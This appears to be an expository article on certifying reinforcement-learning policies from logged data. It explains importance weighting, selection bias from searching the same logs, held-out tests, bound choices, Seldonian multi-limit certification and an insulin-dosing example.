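# Data splitting, candidate selection and multiple comparisons in high-confidence policy certification

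## Why a cost bound fails when the same logs chose the policy

High-confidence policy certification is a part of reinforcement learning, the study of how machines learn to make sequences of decisions. It uses records of an old way of making decisions to judge whether a new way is cheap or safe enough to use. For example, a hospital may have years of treatment records and a proposed rule for dosing a drug. Trying the rule could hurt patients, so analysts first use the records to estimate how it would have done, and they want a statistical guarantee with the estimate. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) provided such guarantees, where earlier methods had given estimates with no stated confidence.

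The guarantee holds for a policy chosen before anyone looked at the logs. Usually, though, an algorithm has searched the same logs to find the policy, which makes the usual bound too optimistic, sometimes by so much that it is worthless.

### Policies, logs and certificates

A policy is a rule that chooses action a in state s with probability π(a|s). A log, or trajectory, records the states, actions, rewards and costs of one episode, such as a patient's hospital stay. The behavior policy, b, produced the logs; it may be a computer program or the habits of a hospital's doctors. A candidate policy is one that a search proposes for certification, and the policy class is the set of policies the search may choose from.

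Let C be the total cost of an episode. The expected cost of a policy π, written J(π), is the long-run average of C over episodes run under π. The cost limit, L, is the largest expected cost a deployed policy may have. Most of the literature works with returns, where higher is better. Cost is negative return, so a lower bound on return becomes an upper bound on cost.

The logs show what happened under b, and the analyst wants to know what would happen under π. Importance weighting gets from one to the other by counting a logged cost more heavily the likelier π is, compared with b, to take the logged actions:

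Ĵ(π) = (1/n) · Σᵢ wᵢCᵢ, where wᵢ is the product, over all steps t of log i, of π(aₜ|sₜ) / b(aₜ|sₜ)

If b gave a patient the high dose with probability 0.25 and π would give it with probability 0.5, that patient's cost gets a weight of 0.5/0.25 = 2. A patient who got a treatment that π never uses gets a weight of zero. The average of Ĵ(π) over all the sets of n logs that b might have produced equals J(π), provided b had some chance of taking every action that π might take. But the ratios multiply from step to step, so the weights can vary widely. If b chooses between two actions with equal probability at each of 20 steps and π is deterministic, about one episode in a million matches π at every step and gets a weight of about a million, while the rest get zero.

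Because Ĵ(π) is noisy, a careful analyst adds a margin to it:

U(π) = Ĵ(π) + t · σ̂/√n

Here σ̂ is the standard deviation of the weighted costs, σ̂/√n is the standard error, and t is a multiplier from Student's t distribution. The multiplier depends on δ, the error rate the user accepts; for δ = 0.05 and many logs, it is about 1.645. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses this one-sided bound and two others. This one treats the average as normally distributed, which is only roughly true. A stricter bound in the paper avoids that assumption but needs more data.

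For a policy π fixed in advance, the probability that U(π) falls below the true cost J(π) is at most δ over the logs that b could have produced. The procedure certifies π when U(π) ≤ L. If the true cost of π exceeds the limit L, π can be certified only if U(π) falls below J(π), so the chance of a false certificate is at most δ. When no policy passes, the procedure returns "no solution found" and the existing policy stays in place. The pass rate, which is how often a procedure certifies a new policy, also matters because a procedure that never certifies anything makes no false certifications but is useless.

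*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives two conditions for importance weighting to be unbiased. The analyst must know b's probabilities, and the candidate policy must be statistically independent of the logs. Searching the logs for a candidate policy breaks the second condition.

Replacing the weights with a model that predicts the outcome of every action is worse. Bastani and colleagues simulated a program for placing refugees in cities in which no policy could beat random placement, yet the usual model-based evaluation reported employment gains of around 60%. Splitting the data does not fix this, because the policy search can exploit errors that a model fitted to the other part of the data would repeat.

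### How a search uses up the error rate

Thomas and colleagues give the smallest possible case, a search that considers two policies, tests both on all the logs, and returns one that passes. If both policies are over the limit, each test wrongly passes its policy with probability at most δ. The search fails if either test does this, so its chance of failure can reach 2δ, which is 10% when the user asked for 5%. It gets that high only if the two tests never fail on the same logs. The chance is 9.75% if they fail independently, and it stays close to 5% if the two policies are nearly identical.

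If each of K policies independently has probability δ of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − δ)^K. The table gives this probability for δ = 0.05 and policies whose true cost is just over the limit, so that each has nearly a 5% chance of passing. The last column gives the average gap between the estimated and true cost of the policy with the lowest estimate, when all K policies have the same true cost and normally distributed errors.

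| Policies tested (K) | Chance that at least one passes | How much better the best one looks than it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 2 | 9.75% | 0.56 standard errors |
| 10 | 40% | 1.54 standard errors |
| 20 | 64% | 1.87 standard errors |
| 100 | 99.4% | 2.51 standard errors |

Policies far over the limit pass much less often than 5% of the time, so a class made up of such policies would produce fewer false certificates than this. But nobody knows the true costs beforehand, so a guarantee has to hold in the worst case.

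The last column explains the middle one. Each estimate is the true cost plus an error. If the policies are equally good, picking the lowest estimate means picking the most negative error. Among 100 policies, that error averages 2.5 standard errors below zero. The upper bound adds only 1.645 standard errors to the estimate, so on average it falls almost one standard error below the true cost.

Collecting more logs shrinks the standard error, and with it the bias in dollars or deaths. But it doesn't change how often policies right at the limit pass, because the margin shrinks in proportion to the standard error.

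Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, and economists call it the winner's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the best estimate will on average fall short of that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. With three equally good options, the average shortfall is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates. It shrinks slowly as the options become more different, because the best estimate then more often belongs to the best option. With options one standard deviation apart, it is still 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler (2007), which corrects a simulation mistake behind the original paper's figure of 0.22. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, show that an evaluation that is unbiased for any fixed policy is optimistic for a policy learned using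 that evaluation.

The size of the effect depends on the data. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tests an estimator that combines importance weights with predicted outcomes, using the same data to choose a policy and evaluate it. The estimated value was 6.9% too high on one benchmark and 23.6% too high on a synthetic one, but two other datasets showed no upward bias. Fitting the outcome predictions on one part of the data and applying them to another, a common precaution, did not remove the bias and generally made it worse. This is unsurprising, since the policy was still chosen using every outcome.

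### Policies that resemble one another

A real policy class often has infinitely many members, but it makes no sense to set K = ∞ in the formula above. Two policies that differ slightly in one dosing threshold give almost the same weight to almost every log. Their estimates therefore err in the same direction, so adding the second policy barely raises the chance of a lucky error.

If every pair of estimates has the same correlation ρ, each estimate's error has a part shared by all the policies and a part of its own. The shared part moves all the estimates up or down together, so it doesn't affect which policy is selected. Only the separate parts contribute to the selection bias, and the bias in the table is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). For 100 policies with ρ = 0.9, it drops from 2.5 standard errors to 0.8, and the chance that at least one policy passes drops from 99.4% to about 19%, which is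 still nearly four times the 5% the user asked for.

Image recognition offers some evidence that real candidates overlap this much. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 classifiers scored on the same public test set. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, against 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Accounting for this overlap guarantees accurate scores for about four times as many models as a standard calculation does.

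If an analyst fixes k models before seeing a test set of size n, the worst error grows very slowly, roughly as √(log k / n). But if each new model may depend on the scores of earlier ones, a simple strategy can push the error up to about √(k/n). An optimizer that adjusts a policy thousands of times to improve its score on the logs is much closer to the second case. The number of policies a search has visited is therefore a poor guide to how optimistic its estimates have become.

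### What importance weighting adds

The errors described so far can arise with any noisy measurement. Importance weighting adds another problem, because the policy under evaluation determines how much each log counts. A search can lower Ĵ(π) by finding actions that led to low costs, but also by favoring policies that avoid the actions b took in high-cost episodes. Those logs then get weights near zero, so their costs add almost nothing to the sum.

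Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, call this problem propensity overfitting. In their example, each input has one right answer out of k, a wrong answer costs 1, and the behavior policy guesses at random. If k is large, the logs contain only a few of the possible answers for each input. A policy that always gives an answer not logged for that input has an estimated cost of exactly zero, the same as a perfect policy, though it may be wrong every time. Scoring by rewards instead of costs doesn't fix the problem, because the search then favors policies that put heavy weight on the logged answers that did well.

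One warning sign is that the weights average 0 for this policy, when they should average about 1. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore divide the weighted sum by the total weight instead of by n, which gives the self-normalized (or weighted) estimator. This estimator is slightly biased but varies much less, and a policy can no longer appear to have zero cost by matching none of the logged actions.

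The search can still choose which logged actions to match. Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill (2022), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions*, point out that a policy can affect what happens to patients after they arrive but not how sick they are on arrival. The estimator does not enforce this. In their example, restated in costs, half of the starting states cost 0 with the right action and 1 otherwise, while the other half cost 2 or 6, depending on the action. The best possible policy has an expected cost of 1. With few logs, only one of which shows a cost of 0, the search copies the logged action in that one state and picks unlogged actions everywhere else. The estimator then puts all its weight on that one log, so the estimated cost is 0. In the states that cost 2 or 6, the policy picks actions whose costs were not logged and may well incur 6 where 2 was available.

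Liu and colleagues argue that checking the policy on a second set of logs may not expose this, since a policy that avoids the hard cases in one set tends to avoid them in the other too. In one version of a simulated tumor treatment, with values on a scale from 0 (random dosing) to 100 (the best known policy), two conventional searches produced policies whose validation scores were 25 and 31 points too high on average. The overestimate was about 5 points when the search could use only actions that the logs showed in similar states. These averages cover only five runs and are noisy. The estimator was also truncated and self-normalized, which makes it biased even for a policy fixed in advance, so part of the error comes from the estimator.

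Unbiased importance weighting can also favor the worse policy, even with only two candidates. *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection* (Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) gives an example with a chain of ten states. Going left earns 1 and leads back to the start. Going right earns nothing until the end of the chain, where every further step right earns 10. The behavior policy chose between left and right at random for 200 steps per episode. One candidate goes left 99% of the time and the other goes right 99% of the time, so they are equally far from the behavior policy, but the second is clearly better. With 1,000 logs, importance weighting scored the worse policy higher about 60% of the time, and the self-normalized version did so about 95% of the time. Both unbiased estimates are correct on average, but the better policy's average comes from rare logs with enormous weights, and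 most sets of logs contain none of them.

Doroudi and colleagues' second example is more worrying for anyone who wants to cap a cost. Half of the episodes last 2 steps and half last 80, and one policy collects a unit at nearly every step of the long ones. Its true average is 39.5 units per episode, but the median importance-weighted estimate was 0.01, because a long episode's weight is the product of many ratios, most of them below one, and is therefore close to zero. The units are rewards in the example, but if they were costs, a high-cost policy would appear to have almost no cost. The t-test margin would not help much, since it is calculated from the same near-zero values. Thomas and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem by weighting returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A log that the candidate would not have produced then counts like the worst possible outcome, so the bound tends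 to be cautious.

### The AI Clinician

Both problems appear in a well-known medical study. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a program that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. According to the code page for Imperial College London's *AI Clinician*, the researchers built 500 models on the training part of MIMIC-III, a database from a Boston hospital. They selected the best policy on the validation part and tested it on eICU-RI, a separate database of American intensive care units.

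The team built each of 500 models on a random 80% of the MIMIC-III patients and scored it on the remaining 20%, counting survival as +100 and death as −100. They kept the model with the highest 95% lower confidence bound, which is the lowest upper bound when stated as a cost. Although each model's bound came from patients not used to build that model, the winning bound was not a valid 95% bound, because it was selected as the best of 500. If the 500 had been independent, the winner would have looked about three standard errors better than it was. The actual figure must be much smaller, because all the models drew on the same patients, but nobody has published it.

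The eICU-RI test avoids this flaw because it evaluated one policy on 79,073 admissions that were not used to choose it. The median estimated value was 84.5 for the program and 56.9 for the doctors.

A fresh database could not fix the weighting. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in most of the 500 models a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors. They attribute this to patients who die despite good care. Those deaths count against the doctors but get almost no weight in the program's score if the program would have acted differently, so it can score well by departing from standard treatment in the hardest cases. Jeter and colleagues rebuilt the method on 5,366 patients and show one whose blood pressure stayed dangerously low for hours while the program recommended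 nothing. The weakness in the scoring does not depend on their reconstruction, but this example does not prove that the published policy would have done the same, because they did not have the original code and used one-hour instead of four-hour time steps.

### Four remedies

The first remedy is to divide the logs into search data, used to produce a single candidate, and test data, used only for one certifying test of that candidate. The second is to test several candidates on the test data and use a stricter threshold to account for the extra chances of a false pass, most simply by dividing δ by the number of tests (the union bound, or Bonferroni correction). The third is to use all the logs for both search and testing, and widen the bound until it holds for every policy in the class at once. The fourth is to add random noise to the search, so that the chosen policy depends only weakly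 on any single log and a modest correction can cover the remaining dependence.

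## The case for one candidate and one held-out test

The simplest remedy is to choose one candidate policy without using the logs that will test it. In his doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas (2015) defends this approach by comparing policy search with ordinary science. Researchers testing a drug may need to know which of many symptoms it reduces, so they have to run many tests and correct for them, which makes each test less sensitive. Someone looking for a better policy needs to find only one, so they can run a single test, which needs no correction.

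Thomas also considered searching all the logs, without a split, for the policy with the best bound and accepting it if that bound passed. In his preliminary experiments, this produced error rates well above δ. Holding back the test logs solves the problem however the search works, whether it tries ten million policies, trains a neural network or starts from a doctor's suggestion. A search that overfits will often produce a candidate that fails the test, which lowers the pass rate but doesn't raise the error rate. Nobody has to count the policies searched or measure how similar they are.

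### The 2015 algorithm and its proof

The algorithm of Thomas and colleagues, restated in costs, has four steps:

1. Put one fifth of the logs in the search data and the rest in the test data.
2. Use the search data to find one candidate policy.
3. Calculate the candidate's upper bound U on expected cost from the test data.
4. Return the candidate if U ≤ L. Otherwise return "no solution found".

In their experiments, step 2 used CMA-ES, an optimizer that tries a batch of policies, keeps the features of those that scored best, and repeats. Any other method of learning from logs would be valid, though the candidate passes the test more often if the search takes that test into account, as the next section explains. The one-fifth share is a rule of thumb.

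The proof works by treating the search data as already known. Write S for the search data and T for the test data.

- Suppose S turns out to be some particular set of logs, s. The search turns s into one policy, πₛ. If the search uses random numbers, count them as part of s.
- The logs are independent of one another, so knowing s reveals nothing about T. The test data are still a fresh sample from the behavior policy, and πₛ is a policy fixed before anyone looked at them.
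- As the previous section showed, a policy fixed in advance gets a false certificate with probability at most δ.
- The chance of a false certificate is thus at most δ for every possible s. Averaging over all the values that S might take gives

P(false certificate) = Σₛ P(S = s) · P(false certificate | S = s) ≤ δ.

The second step fails when the search uses all the logs, because fixing the search data then fixes the test data too. That leaves no randomness in the bound on which to base a probability statement.

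The proof assumes that future data will come from the same process as the logs. If a hospital changes its antibiotics after recording the logs, that assumption no longer holds for its patients. Thomas and colleagues warn that the guarantee is then only approximate, and no way of splitting the logs can fix that.

### Exact and approximate bounds

Step 3 needs a lower bound on return that holds for a fixed policy, and the 2015 paper tries three. Let Gᵢ be the return of the episode in log i, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let Xᵢ = wᵢGᵢ be its weighted return. The average of Xᵢ over all possible logs is the candidate's expected return, provided the behavior policy has some chance of taking any action the candidate might take.

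The difficulty is that X is usually tiny and occasionally enormous. In an example from Thomas, a program moves around a small grid for up to 100 steps, with four possible moves at each. The true expected return was 0.90. In 500,000 logs from a policy that moved at random, about 70% of the weighted returns were close to zero and the largest was 68, but the largest possible value was about 10⁶⁰. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard way to bound an average without assuming a normal distribution, has a margin proportional to this largest possible value, so it gives no useful bound here.

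The paper's exact bound gets around this by cutting off every weighted return at a threshold c. With Yᵢ = min(Xᵢ, c), the lower bound is

ℓ = Ȳ − √(2 ln(2/δ) · V/n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where Ȳ is the average of the Yᵢ, V is their sample variance and n is the number of logs used. Cutting off large values can only reduce the average, so a valid lower bound on the average of Y is also a valid lower bound on the average of X. The threshold c now takes the place of the largest possible value. A low threshold discards much of the return and a high one inflates the last term, so the choice of c matters a great deal.

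Choosing c is itself a small selection problem. The formula is valid only if c does not depend on the logs used to calculate the bound, so the algorithm picks c using one twentieth of the test logs and calculates the bound from the rest. Thomas points out that an earlier method set its threshold at the fifth-largest weight in the same data it used for the bound, which made the bound only approximate.

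The second is the approximate Student's t bound from the previous section. At δ = 0.05, it subtracts about 1.645 standard errors, while the exact bound subtracts 2.7 standard errors plus 8.6c/(n − 1). Even without that last term, the exact bound would need about 2.7 times as many logs to get the same margin from equally variable data.

The third is the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap, which draws 2,000 new samples from the test logs, with replacement, and averages each one. A low percentile of those averages, adjusted for bias and skew, becomes the lower bound. This bound is also approximate, because resampling the test logs only estimates how much the average would vary across new logs.

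Thomas and colleagues compared the three methods by using each to compute a 95% lower bound on artificial data with a long upper tail. The exact bound never failed in 100,000 trials. The t bound failed less than 5% of the time with small samples, and its failure rate approached 5% as the samples grew. The bootstrap bound failed around 5% of the time. When Thomas repeated the comparison with a million trials for a dissertation, the bootstrap's failure rate was slightly above 5%. Thomas and colleagues call the algorithm "safe" with the exact bound and "semi-safe" with the t or bootstrap bound. They defend the approximate bounds by noting that medical researchers routinely rely on them, and that assuming an unchanging environment may be a bigger error than assuming the sample mean is normally distributed.

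### How many logs a certificate takes

Mountain Car is a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Thomas and colleagues ran the algorithm on it 100 times at each of four data sizes, with δ = 0.05 and the limit set at an estimate of the starting policy's performance. The exact bound never certified a new policy with 50 logs, but it produced improvements with 900. All three bounds led to an optimal policy with 5,000 logs. The bootstrap needed the fewest logs and the exact bound the most. These results are for a plain search. When the search used cross-validation to limit overfitting, the exact bound produced improvements with 400 logs instead of 900.

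The formula explains the failure at 50 logs. The split leaves 40 for the test, and choosing c uses two of those, which leaves 38 for the bound. The algorithm never sets c below 1, so with 38 logs the last term alone subtracts at least 0.23 from a return that cannot exceed 1. With 900 logs, 684 remain for the bound, and the same term can be as small as 0.013.

An advertising example in Thomas's dissertation shows that the exact bound can miss most of a real improvement. In a simulator built from a company's data, visitors clicked on 0.432% of the advertisements shown by the current policy and on 0.496% of those shown by a new one, an increase of about 15%. From 100,000 logs, the 95% lower bound on the new policy's click rate was 0.447%. This certified that the new policy was better, but it guaranteed an increase of only about 3%.

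Still, these requirements were modest for the time. Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration (2002), the main earlier method with a comparable guarantee, needed more logs to make one change on a 4 × 4 grid than Thomas and colleagues used in their whole experiment. However, it is guaranteed to find an improvement if the current policy is far enough from the best one, whereas the split algorithm may return "no solution found" indefinitely.

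### Turning a bound on return into a bound on cost

Replacing returns with costs in the formulas and adding the margin instead of subtracting it can produce false certificates. Two features of importance weighting pull the estimate down, which is safe when showing that a return is high enough but dangerous when showing that a cost is low enough.

One problem is that the logged data may lack actions the candidate would take. Suppose a hospital has only ever given a low dose, which has a cost of 0, and the candidate gives the low dose to half the patients and a high dose to the rest. Each high dose has a cost of 1, so the candidate's true expected cost is 0.5. Every logged patient has a weight of 0.5 and a cost of 0, so every weighted cost is 0, and so is the estimate. The t bound's margin is also 0 because the values don't vary, so the candidate passes any limit.

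The other is the threshold c. If one of 100 logs has a weight of 50 and a cost of 1, and the rest have zero cost, the average weighted cost is 0.5. Capping each weighted cost at 1 lowers the average to 0.01 and removes the evidence that the policy has a high cost. An upper bound on the capped average is therefore not an upper bound on the true cost.

The repair is to turn costs into returns before weighting them. Let K be the cost divided by C_max, the largest cost an episode can have, with zero as the smallest. Calculate a lower bound ℓ on the expected value of 1 − K, using the weighted values wᵢ(1 − Kᵢ), and convert it back:

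U(π) = C_max · (1 − ℓ)

If ℓ is above the true expected value of 1 − K with probability at most δ, then U is below the true cost with probability at most δ. Missing actions and truncation lower ℓ, which raises U and makes the certificate harder to get.

A line of algebra shows what the repair does to the estimate. Writing w̄ for the average weight,

1 − (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ(1 − Kᵢ) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢKᵢ + (1 − w̄).

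The right-hand side is the ordinary cost estimate plus the amount by which the average weight falls short of 1. In effect, the repair assigns the largest possible cost to whatever part of the candidate's behavior is missing from the logs. In the hospital example, the average weight is 0.5, so the estimated cost rises from 0 to 0.5, which is correct. If the high dose cost 0.2 instead, the estimate would still be 0.5, although the true expected cost would be 0.1. Overestimating the cost in this way might block a good policy, but it would not lead to certifying a bad one.

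Thomas warns against weighting the costs before subtracting them from their largest possible value, because in a problem like the grid the largest possible weighted cost is around 10⁶⁰.

The repair also helps the t bound. When a sample misses the rare large values, its average and its margin are both too small, as in the previous section's example of long episodes. This makes a lower bound cautious but causes an upper bound to fail too often. On the artificial data described above, the estimated failure rate of a nominal 95% upper bound, calculated using a standard correction for skewness, is roughly 8% with 20 samples and 6% with 200.

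The repair does not help the self-normalized estimator, which divides by the total weight and so removes the shortfall. In the hospital example, that estimator gives a cost of zero however many logs there are, whether the analyst weights costs or returns. The repair also fails if C_max is a guess. An analyst who sets it to the highest cost seen so far will understate the cost of any policy that can do worse.

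### Several limits at once

A hospital may want to limit deaths, kidney damage and spending all at once. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, extended the method to problems like this, and *Science* published a version of the work in 2019. They call the approach Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The user supplies measures of bad behavior and an error rate for each. The designer's job is to find an algorithm, a, that performs well and, for every limit i, satisfies

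P(Jᵢ(a(D)) ≤ Lᵢ) ≥ 1 − δᵢ,

where D is the data, a(D) is the policy the algorithm returns, and Jᵢ is that policy's expected cost of type i. "No solution found" counts as meeting every limit, which makes sense only if the existing policy can stay in place. The requirement applies to the algorithm because a particular policy is either over the limit or not. The chance comes from the data, which determine the policy that the algorithm returns. Algorithms that meet the requirement with exact bounds are Seldonian, and those that use approximate ones, such as Student's t, are quasi-Seldonian.

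As before, one part of the data produces a single candidate, and the other part tests it against every limit. *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a tutorial from the University of Massachusetts, tests each limit at its full δᵢ, with no correction for the number of limits. This is valid despite the previous section's warnings about running many tests, because the candidate must pass all of them, whereas the earlier searches needed only one policy to pass.

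We can prove this by again holding the search data fixed, which fixes the candidate. If the candidate meets every limit, no false certificate is possible. Otherwise, it exceeds some limit j. It must pass test j to be certified, which happens with probability at most δⱼ. Requiring it to pass the other tests too cannot raise its chance of certification. So the probability of certifying a policy that breaks at least one limit is never more than the largest δᵢ. Statisticians call this an intersection–union test. The proof needs no assumption about how the tests are related, so they can all use the same test logs.

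When one candidate must pass ten limits, each tested at δ = 0.05, the chance of a false certificate stays at or below 5%. With ten candidates and one limit, that chance could reach 40% if the tests were independent, and 50% in the worst case. Adding limits also lowers the pass rate. If a good candidate has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it passes all ten only 35% of the time.

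This is more than the Seldonian definition requires. The definition allows each limit to fail separately with its own probability, and Thomas and colleagues advise users who want several limits to hold together to combine them into one. With a single candidate that must pass every test, the joint guarantee holds without combining the limits. They are also more cautious than necessary in their example of predicting students' grades, where the gap between the average errors for men and women must lie between −0.05 and 0.05. They test each end of that range at δ/2, but the true gap cannot be too high and too low at once, so testing each end at the full δ would still keep the chance of a false pass to at most δ.

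### An insulin example

*Seldonian Toolkit*, by Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, presents free software that carries out the split, the search and the test. One of the toolkit's worked examples, the diabetes *Example*, amounts to a cost certificate for insulin doses.

People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals to keep their blood glucose from rising too high. Too much insulin pushes it too low, a condition called hypoglycemia that can cause confusion, coma and death. Many patients use a formula to set the dose:

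dose = carbohydrates in the meal / CR + (current glucose − target glucose) / CF

In the example, each log is one simulated day of one virtual patient, and the only action is choosing the patient's personal settings, CR and CF, that morning. The behavior policy draws CR at random between 5 and 15 and CF between 15 and 25, a range that represents a doctor's first guess. A candidate policy draws them from a smaller square inside that range, with a third of its area. The developers fixed the area because when the search could also change it, the square shrank until it contained only a few logged days.

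The cost measures hypoglycemia. The simulator records glucose every three minutes, and each reading g below the target of 108 mg/dL has a cost of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ · (108 − g)⁵. (The formula in the tutorial omits the fifth power, but the code includes it.) A reading of 70 has a cost of about 1.2, and a reading of 36 has a cost of 29. The day's cost is the average over all readings. If glucose goes below 36 or above 350, the simulation stops and the rest of the day is assigned a cost of 29, so a day's cost cannot exceed 29. The cost limit is 5.4, the average over 5,000 other simulated days under the doctor's range. A certificate at δ = 0.05 therefore means that the narrower settings cause no more hypoglycemia than the doctor's range did.

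Days with settings inside the candidate's square all get the same weight, and all other days get a weight of zero. The example uses an estimator designed for this situation, which averages the days inside the square. Because the square lies within the doctor's range, the candidate has no missing actions and the cost needs no correction.

The developers generated data sets of up to 2,500 days, kept half of each for the test, and ran 100 trials at each of ten sizes. They then checked each certified policy on 2,000 new simulated days. The algorithm began to certify policies with about 15 days of data and did so in every trial from about 1,000 days. No certified policy exceeded the limit.

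The result is better evidence about the pass rate than about the error rate, because with larger data sets the test had few bad candidates to reject. Both searches were already optimizing partly to avoid hypoglycemia, and a comparison algorithm that ignored the limit and skipped the test also stopped exceeding the limit once it had more than about 100 days of data.

The earliest certificates also rest on an approximation. With 15 days of data, the test set has seven or eight days, and two or three of them fall inside the square. If a policy's daily cost were always either 0 or 29, with an average just over 5.4, three test days would all have zero cost about 54% of the time. A bound that is valid for every possible distribution therefore could not certify a policy at δ = 0.05 from so few days. It would need at least 15 zero-cost days inside the square, or about 90 days of data in all.

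A thousand days is almost three years, a long time for one patient to wait for a reliable pass. The earlier diabetes simulation by Thomas and colleagues was more encouraging. The algorithm found improvements with three to six months of data, and in 200 trials it never changed the treatment in a way that increased hypoglycemia.

### How information leaks between the two parts

The proof requires the test data to still be a fresh sample when the search ends. Common data analysis habits can break this condition even when the two parts share no logs.

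The search data and the test data can share patients. If a patient has five hospital stays and an analyst assigns stays at random, some will probably end up in each part. The policy chosen in the search can then fit that patient's peculiarities and score better on the test because of them. The same happens with people who visit a website repeatedly. Assigning all of a patient's or user's data to one part prevents this.

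Repeated stays also distort the margin, even after a proper split. Suppose every patient in the test data has five stays, and the weighted costs of any two stays by the same patient have a correlation of 0.5. The true standard error is then √3 times what the usual formula gives, and a policy right at the limit would pass about 17% of the time instead of 5%. Averaging each patient's stays and treating patients as the independent units avoids this. Real days of diabetes treatment have the same problem because one day's glucose affects the next, though the simulated days in the toolkit's example were independent.

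Preprocessing is easier to overlook. An analyst might use all the logs to choose the policy's input measurements, group patients into types, or remove outliers, and only then split the data. If those choices depended on who lived and who died, the candidate depends on outcomes in the test data. Rescaling patients' ages by the overall average would do little harm, but selecting the ten measurements that best predicted death could do a lot. The safe procedure is to make these choices using only the search data and apply them unchanged to the test data.

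Analysts often set the cost limit at the average cost of the existing policy. If they calculate that average from the test logs, the limit depends on the same random sample as the candidate's bound, and the proof no longer applies. The toolkit's example avoids this by using separate days, but δ does not cover the error in its estimated limit of 5.4.

The last way test data can leak into the policy is through retraining after the test. In much of machine learning, it is normal to choose a method using part of the data and then retrain on all of it, since more data usually gives a better model. Here, the certificate would not apply to the retrained policy, which is a different policy, chosen partly with the test data and never tested. It may well be better than the one that passed, but proving that would require new logs. The policy that goes into use has to be the one that passed, even though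 it learned from only a fifth of the data.

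## Searching for a candidate that will pass the test

The held-out test is valid however the search works, so the search only needs to find a good policy that will pass. The policy that looks best on the search data often fails. Suppose a hospital wants a dosing rule that saves as many patients as possible while keeping kidney damage under a limit. If stronger doses save more lives but harm more kidneys, the rule that appears to save the most patients will use strong doses and will probably exceed the limit. The hospital then gets "no solution found", even if a rule with slightly weaker doses would have passed.

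The University of Massachusetts tutorial therefore restricts the search to policies predicted to pass the test and picks the best performer among them.

### Predicting the result of the test

The search must not use the test data, but the analyst already knows the test's formula and how many logs it will use. That is enough to calculate a predicted bound:

Û(π) = Ĵ_S(π) + t · σ̂_S(π)/√n_T

Here Ĵ_S(π) and σ̂_S(π) are the average and standard deviation of the policy's estimated costs on the search data, n_T is the number of test logs, and t is the multiplier the test will use. If Û(π) ≤ L, the search predicts that π will pass.

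The formula uses the size of the test data because the test's margin depends on it. If one fifth of the logs are search data, a margin based on the number of search logs would be twice as wide as the test's margin, and the search would discard policies that could pass. Thomas and colleagues predict all three of their bounds this way. For the bootstrap, they draw samples of n_T logs, with replacement, from the smaller search set. If the test converts costs to returns before weighting them, the prediction should do the same.

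The search also needs a way to score policies that it expects to fail. UMass Amherst's *Candidate Selection*, a later page of the tutorial, uses Powell's method, an optimizer that improves a solution along one direction at a time and has no built-in way to handle limits. The limits therefore go into the score that it maximizes:

- If Û_i(π) ≤ L_i for every limit i, the score is f̂(π), the policy's estimated performance on the search data.
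- Otherwise, the score is −100,000 − Σᵢ max(0, Û_i(π) − L_i).

With a limit of 0.2, a policy with a predicted bound of 0.25 scores −100,000.05, and one with a predicted bound of 0.22 scores −100,000.02. The optimizer can use this small difference to move toward lower predicted bounds. If every failing policy scored exactly −100,000, an optimizer that started among them would have no difference in scores to follow.

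The constant has to be lower than any real performance score. If a hospital measured performance as negative dollars spent, a good policy could score −150,000, and with a constant above that, the optimizer would rank a policy that breaks the limit higher. Thomas and colleagues did not need a constant, because their performance measure and their limit concerned the same return. Their search scores a policy by its estimated return if the policy is predicted to pass, and by its predicted lower bound if not. They estimate the return with the self-normalized estimator, whose bias cannot invalidate the certificate because the test does not use that estimator.

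### Why the prediction is too optimistic

The predicted bound is a reasonable guess for a policy chosen in advance, but it tends to be too optimistic for the winner of a search, because the search favors policies that look good by chance (the winner's curse). Importance weighting can also make the predicted margin too small for such a policy.

Even without these errors, many candidates would fail. When performance and cost conflict, the best policy that satisfies Û(π) ≤ L usually lies right at the limit. If its search estimate is exactly right, the test average is equally likely to fall above or below the passing mark, so the candidate has only a 50% chance of passing. Any optimism in the estimate lowers that chance. *SNPL* (2025), a paper on improving policies under several goals, notes that candidates often fail the test for this reason when the effects are small compared with the noise.

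The Massachusetts tutorial reports that the plain prediction can work well when performance and the limits are aligned, but tends to be over-confident when they conflict, probably because of overfitting. Its remedy, which its authors call "a hack", is to double the predicted margin:

Ĵ_S(π) + 2t · σ̂_S(π)/√n_T ≤ L

Suppose the cost limit is 0.2, each policy's costs have a standard deviation of 0.5, and δ = 0.05. There are 400 search logs and 600 test logs. The test's margin is 1.647 × 0.5/√600 ≈ 0.034, so a candidate passes if its average cost on the test data is at most 0.166. The plain rule accepts candidates whose average cost on the search data is at most 0.166, and the doubled rule lowers that threshold to 0.133.

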